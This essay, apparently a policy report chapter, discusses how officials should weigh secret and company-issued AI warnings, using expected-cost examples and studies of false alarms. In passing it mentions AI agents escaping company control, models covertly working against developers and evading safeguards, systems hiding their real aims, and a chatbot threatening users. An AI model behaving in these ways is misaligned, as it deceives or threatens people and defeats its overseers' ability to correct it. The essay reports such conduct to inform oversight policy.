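They did not name the companies or the affected systems. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story, reports that an American official would say only that the discovery was different from one Anthropic had published that week. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that the government or its partners had briefed his firm. "Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote. "No, we can't give you all the details yet." La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Cloudflare and seven other large companies publicly supported the agencies' advice.

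That advice was specific even though the evidence was secret. The NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. It also told them to isolate and monitor anything they couldn't fix immediately. Because the new standards already existed, operators could adopt them without knowing what was wrong with the old methods. An executive order had also brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030.

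The secrecy still caused trouble, because readers had no evidence to help them reconcile two official statements. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA's own advisory called the discoveries, taken together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", while the joint statement it signed the same day was much calmer. Both can be true, since a threat may be serious without being immediate. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts explained the next day that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

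Because Anthropic published its finding, specialists could give their own opinions of it. On 30 November the company released papers describing a new theoretical approach to the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, having first shared drafts with outside cryptographers. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University said an attack would need computing power beyond anything realistic, and Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. A minister could ask any of these people how worried to be about Anthropic's result. For the secret finding, the minister had only the word of the agencies, which had reached their judgement with help from the firms that made the discovery.

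The difference may be justified. If the secret finding is closer to a practical attack, publishing it would help criminals and foreign governments before anyone had upgraded. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could use an unknown weakness for either purpose. It did publish a warning, and nothing suggests that it held this weakness back for espionage, but outsiders have no way to check.

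### Who checks a secret warning?

The best argument for secrecy is that it gives companies time to fix problems. Security researchers have long given software makers time, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. Companies may also tell an agency more, and sooner, if they don't expect what they say to be used against them in a lawsuit. Anthropic's early briefings about Mythos probably depended on some trust of this kind.

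These reasons justify delaying disclosure, mainly of technical detail. They don't justify never telling the public how many times a company lost control of its agents. Keeping a finding inside the company also carries some risk, because hackers can steal it.

The main problem with secrecy is that a confidential warning comes from an interested party and nobody independent corrects it. A company that wants to look responsible may exaggerate a danger, and one that fears regulation may play it down. When Reagan's science adviser played down global warming in 1983, scientists and journalists could read the same reports and argue with him. An official can dismiss a confidential report from an AI company without any outsider knowing the report existed.

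Governments have also withheld evaluations of their own. In October 2024 NIST ran an exercise in which outside researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in August 2025 that NIST never published the results. People familiar with the work told him that officials had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. In September 2025 NIST published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. Neither trade secrets nor national security seems to explain why NIST published one evaluation and not the other, though two cases can't prove that politics determines what gets published.

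Accounts of how Mythos performed on classified American systems conflict because the results have not been published. A one-page public summary could have shown which account was closer to the truth without identifying any weaknesses. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings on the Anthropic agent, so outsiders could rate that incident.

Companies can partly address the problem of secrecy by giving outside evaluators access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They get "deep access" to unreleased models, source code, training data and the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The evaluators can check claims that no minister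 could, and OpenAI expects them to report publicly.

OpenAI chose these evaluators, though, and grants access according to what it thinks each evaluation needs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The state reporting laws require developers to report, so an evaluator who found something alarming would not have to tell any government. But California's emergency office accepts reports from the public, and an evaluator could report there if its contract with OpenAI allowed it.

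## How much evidence should officials wait for?

An official who can see all of a company's records may still be unable to tell whether a danger is real, because the records show what an AI agent did last month and the warning may be about what its successor will do in two years. The official has to choose between acting on the available evidence and waiting for more.

### The evidence dilemma

Officials deciding how much evidence to wait for face an evidence dilemma. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, says that AI systems are gaining capabilities rapidly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm.

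An early measure can go wrong even if lawmakers draft it carefully. Some rules apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since made large gains by letting models use more computing power when answering, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than lawmakers expected.

Waiting does not by itself produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that companies keep to themselves. In one study they cite, language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so an official who waited for more results from those tests would not have learned of the problem.

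The dilemma is sharpest for loss of control, because experts disagree more about how likely it is than they do for most other AI risks. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues warned that if AI advanced extremely fast and systems commonly hid their real aims, waiting until the risk was clear might not leave enough time to prepare. They also told policymakers to consider the cost of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises.

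### An invented example

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and that if it is, it will do £100 billion of harm. A precaution costs £1 billion and would avert half the harm if the government took it now. The government could instead wait until it knows whether the danger is real and pay for the precaution only if it is, but by then the precaution may work less well.

The expected cost of each choice is its average cost over many such cases.

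| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 5% × 100 | 5 |
| Act now | 1 + 5% × 50 | 3.5 |
| Wait, if a late precaution averts a quarter of the harm | 5% × (1 + 75) | 3.8 |
| Wait, if a late precaution averts 40% of the harm | 5% × (1 + 60) | 3.05 |

Acting now beats never acting, but whether it beats waiting depends on how well a late precaution works. To find the break-even point, let *s* be the share of the harm that a late precaution averts. Waiting and acting now cost the same when

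0.05 × (1 + 100 × (1 − *s*)) = 3.5

Dividing both sides by 0.05 gives 1 + 100 × (1 − *s*) = 70, so 1 − *s* is 0.69 and *s* is 0.31. The government should wait if a late precaution would avert more than 31% of the harm, and otherwise act now.

Comparing what waiting saves with what it loses gives the same answer. Waiting saves the price of the precaution in the 95% of cases where the danger isn't real, an average saving of 0.95. Each percentage point of effectiveness lost by waiting reduces that saving by 0.05. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the precaution loses fewer than 19 points, which means its effectiveness must stay above 31% (50 minus 19).

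An official needs to know how likely the danger is and how much worse the options will be once the truth is clear. Someone could repair an ordinary office computer with the year-2000 fault after it failed, so waiting probably made the options hardly any worse. With asbestos, waiting made them much worse, because a ban does not help people who have already breathed the dust.

### What the example leaves out

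Ministers don't get a reliable figure of 5%, and a small change in the figure can reverse the decision. At 3%, acting now costs 2.5, while waiting costs 2.28 even if a late precaution averts only a quarter of the harm, so waiting is better. Experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by far more than two percentage points. An official who found 1% and 9% equally believable could average them to get 5%, but that only makes sense if the people giving those figures have some way of knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

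The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI is "not meaningful", because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this passage.

The example also assumes that the precaution does no harm. The American swine flu programme of 1976 did cause harm, as Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new flu virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–1919.

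One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others reportedly discussed this during a break and rejected it because they thought too many people would die before the vaccine reached them. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population.

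The pandemic never came, and officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. Many of the scientists who advised Ford had thought that the vaccine was safe and that there was little to lose. In the invented example, if side effects add 1 to the cost of a precaution, acting now costs 4.5. Waiting costs less, at 3.85, even when a late precaution averts only a quarter of the harm.

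Finally, the truth may become clear too late or never. An official who waits for an answer that doesn't come never acts, which leads to a loss of 5. Even if a late precaution would avert 40% of the harm, waiting is better than acting now only if the chance of a clear answer in time is above about 77%. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so waiting for a settled answer about asbestos would have been a poor choice.

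### How often do warnings prove false?

Critics of precaution have published long lists of dangers that they think governments took too seriously. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 such cases from books, articles, websites and interviews, and judged that only four were real false alarms. This matters because officials would have good reason to wait if most alarming reports turned out to be wrong.

Under their strict definition, the authorities must have suspected a risk and introduced a measure to reduce it, such as a ban, restriction or warning label. Later evidence must then have shown with at least "high confidence" that the activity didn't pose that risk. The term comes from an older scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which it meant 67–95%. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on journal articles.

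Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

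Besides swine flu, the false alarms were saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 after the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that appears irrelevant in humans. The Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, although later reviews found irradiated food safe. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a blight to destroy much of the harvest again. The blight returned but did far less damage.

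Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives*, where he welcomed the idea of counting false alarms but argued that the criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real. He complained, for example, that Hansen and his colleagues had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and had treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms are few.

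An article on the website of Cambridge Network, a British business network, objects that this definition counts an alarm as false only if a government has regulated. For example, a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell in the meantime. Hansen and Tickner leave the case out because health agencies never restricted the vaccine and kept recommending it. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but a minister who wants to know how often warnings are wrong would count it.

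The figure of four in 88 could also understate the share of false alarms. More than a third of the cases were undecided, and if all of those proved to be false alarms, the total would be 36. Of the 32 cases that the two researchers classed as real risks or false alarms, four, or one in eight, were false alarms. More importantly, the sample can't show what share of all warnings prove false, because it includes only warnings that somebody had publicly called false. It omits both warnings that everyone accepts were right and mistaken warnings that officials quietly ignored.

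Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their explanation for finding so few makes this less certain. They suggest that regulators demand so much evidence, and move so slowly, that few mistaken warnings lead to a rule. If so, governments that acted earlier would also make more mistakes. The study is good evidence that regulators don't constantly overreact, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they lowered their standards. The European Environment Agency is more cautious, advising in one of its twelve lessons that governments avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are "reasonable grounds for concern".

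### Should governments act, investigate or adapt?

Casper and colleagues think that a demand for more evidence can itself be a way of delaying action. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company's campaign of denial: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." They also ask readers to guess which of three statements came from the debate on AI. The statements are from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 argument against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill.

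They add that the existing evidence is skewed towards what is easy to study or has happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings. Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why.

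Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. But they consider it a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because these rules produce the missing information. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States had each adopted one.

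They think such rules impose little burden, and call the cost of some unnecessary registration paperwork practically negligible. That may be right for large companies, but reports are useful only if an agency has people who can understand them. A duty to document dangers could also make staff more careful about what they write down, as corporate lawyers already advise them to be.

Casper and colleagues particularly criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article that Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors published in 2024. It argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues find its milestones too vague and point out that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the article didn't list. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument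 is wrong.

Advocates of evidence-based policy have since put more weight on producing the evidence. They want governments to encourage both developers and outsiders to test AI systems before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, and track harm after release. They would also protect independent researchers, who risk losing access or facing legal action for bypassing a model's safeguards to study it. For each danger, they ask how much AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as a search engine.

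The invented example supports this approach under some conditions. Suppose a reporting rule costs 0.2 and reveals the truth early enough for a late precaution to avert 40% of the harm instead of 25%. Waiting then costs 3.25 in total, compared with 3.5 for acting now. But if the rule produces no useful answer in time, the government has paid for it and is still exposed to the harm.

California took a middle course. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI bill in September 2024, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and asked three senior academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepted the demand for evidence but used a broader definition, which includes predictions, simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with other industries, as well as harm that has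 already happened. It also warned that early choices about a technology are hard to reverse, which in the example means that late precautions lose much of their effect.

Bommasani and colleagues call their principle "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems, outsiders would check it, and the law would protect whistleblowers and the researchers who do the checking. The group took no position on any particular bill, though California's SB 53 now contains several of these measures. If officials define evidence broadly, they don't have to wait for a disaster before acting, but it is harder for them to decide when they have enough.

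In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades because people and organisations change slowly. That would leave time to notice and correct problems. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to restrictions on who can build AI. They fear such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and make society more fragile.

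Resilience has a clear advantage for an official who distrusts every probability, because better computer security is useful even if the warning about AI is false. Its net cost may therefore be close to zero, in which case there is no reason to delay. Giving defenders early access to Mythos was one such measure. The forecast of slow change is less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week, although chatting with an AI system is a smaller change than reorganising a company around one. Outside defences may also do little about a system that escapes its developer's control faster than people can respond.

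*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets different policies for different risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks. The paper rejects waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms, but defers addressing some risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. Deferral works only if safety research speeds up at the same time, so that researchers can still anticipate the deferred risks.

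These camps agree on more than their arguments suggest. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor belonged to the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. All of them can support some form of reporting and outside testing. They mainly disagree about whether governments should restrict the technology itself while the evidence is limited, and their answers depend on how much time they expect to have.

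### When the warning comes from the company

Industries normally deny that their products are dangerous. When evidence grew that American workers were developing lung disease at permitted levels of exposure to the metal beryllium, the industry hired public relations and "product defence" firms to dispute that evidence, according to the European Environment Agency. AI companies are unusual in warning that their own product might cause a catastrophe, and many people suspect an ulterior motive.

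The warnings could benefit the companies. Calling a model dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and strict rules might help large companies that can afford to comply by keeping out smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favour. But alarming officials can also hurt a company, as the order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models in June 2026 suggests. Researchers who don't work for AI companies, including Bengio, give similar warnings. A company can also profit from a warning that is sincere and true.

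An official can allow for a company's business motive for issuing warnings without guessing whether the company is sincere. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 possible dangers are real. A company that warned about 90% of the real dangers, but also about 60% of the unreal ones because warnings help its business, would issue 45 true warnings and 570 false ones, so about 7% of its warnings would be true. A source that warned about 90% of the real dangers but only 10% of the unreal ones would issue 45 true warnings and 95 false ones, so about 32% would be true.

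The company's warning therefore still raises the probability, from 5% to 7%, but by much less than the disinterested warning would. If a late precaution would avert 40% of the harm, acting now becomes the better choice once the probability passes about 9%. The disinterested warning would justify acting now, but the company's wouldn't, at least until somebody had checked it.

An official can check a company's warning more easily by separating what the company has observed from what it predicts and what it wants. Outsiders with access could check what Mythos was able to do, but nobody can test a prediction about 2030 in the same way, so the official has to judge it by its reasoning and the forecaster's record. The remedy the company proposes is the best evidence of its motives. A rule that would slow the company as much as its rivals is less suspicious than one it already meets and they don't.

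It also helps to ask what someone loses by giving a warning, as Jacob Coxon lost his Anthropic shares, and whether anyone with the opposite interest agrees. Officials should treat reassurance the same way. A company has an obvious reason to say its model is safe, and an adviser with shares in AI companies may have a similar reason to call for more research. Campaign groups and safety researchers, in turn, may lose funding if the danger seems small. Bengio and colleagues note that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems, which is why they consider independent evaluators especially valuable.

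In 1976, Ford's budget office prepared a briefing paper with three questions that officials could ask about any such warning: how likely the epidemic was, how serious it would be, and whether scientists fully agreed with the recommendation. Ford put the proposal to a meeting of leading experts, who backed it unanimously. Many of them later said that the discussion had felt like a formality and that Ford seemed to have already decided. A minister would learn more by asking for the best opposing argument in writing before the meeting.

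Two congressmen, Henry Waxman and Andrew Maguire, objected to the vaccination programme because they suspected it would bring vaccine makers huge profits. The programme proved unnecessary, but the alarm had come from government scientists who had no vaccine to sell and had trusted theories about when flu epidemics return.
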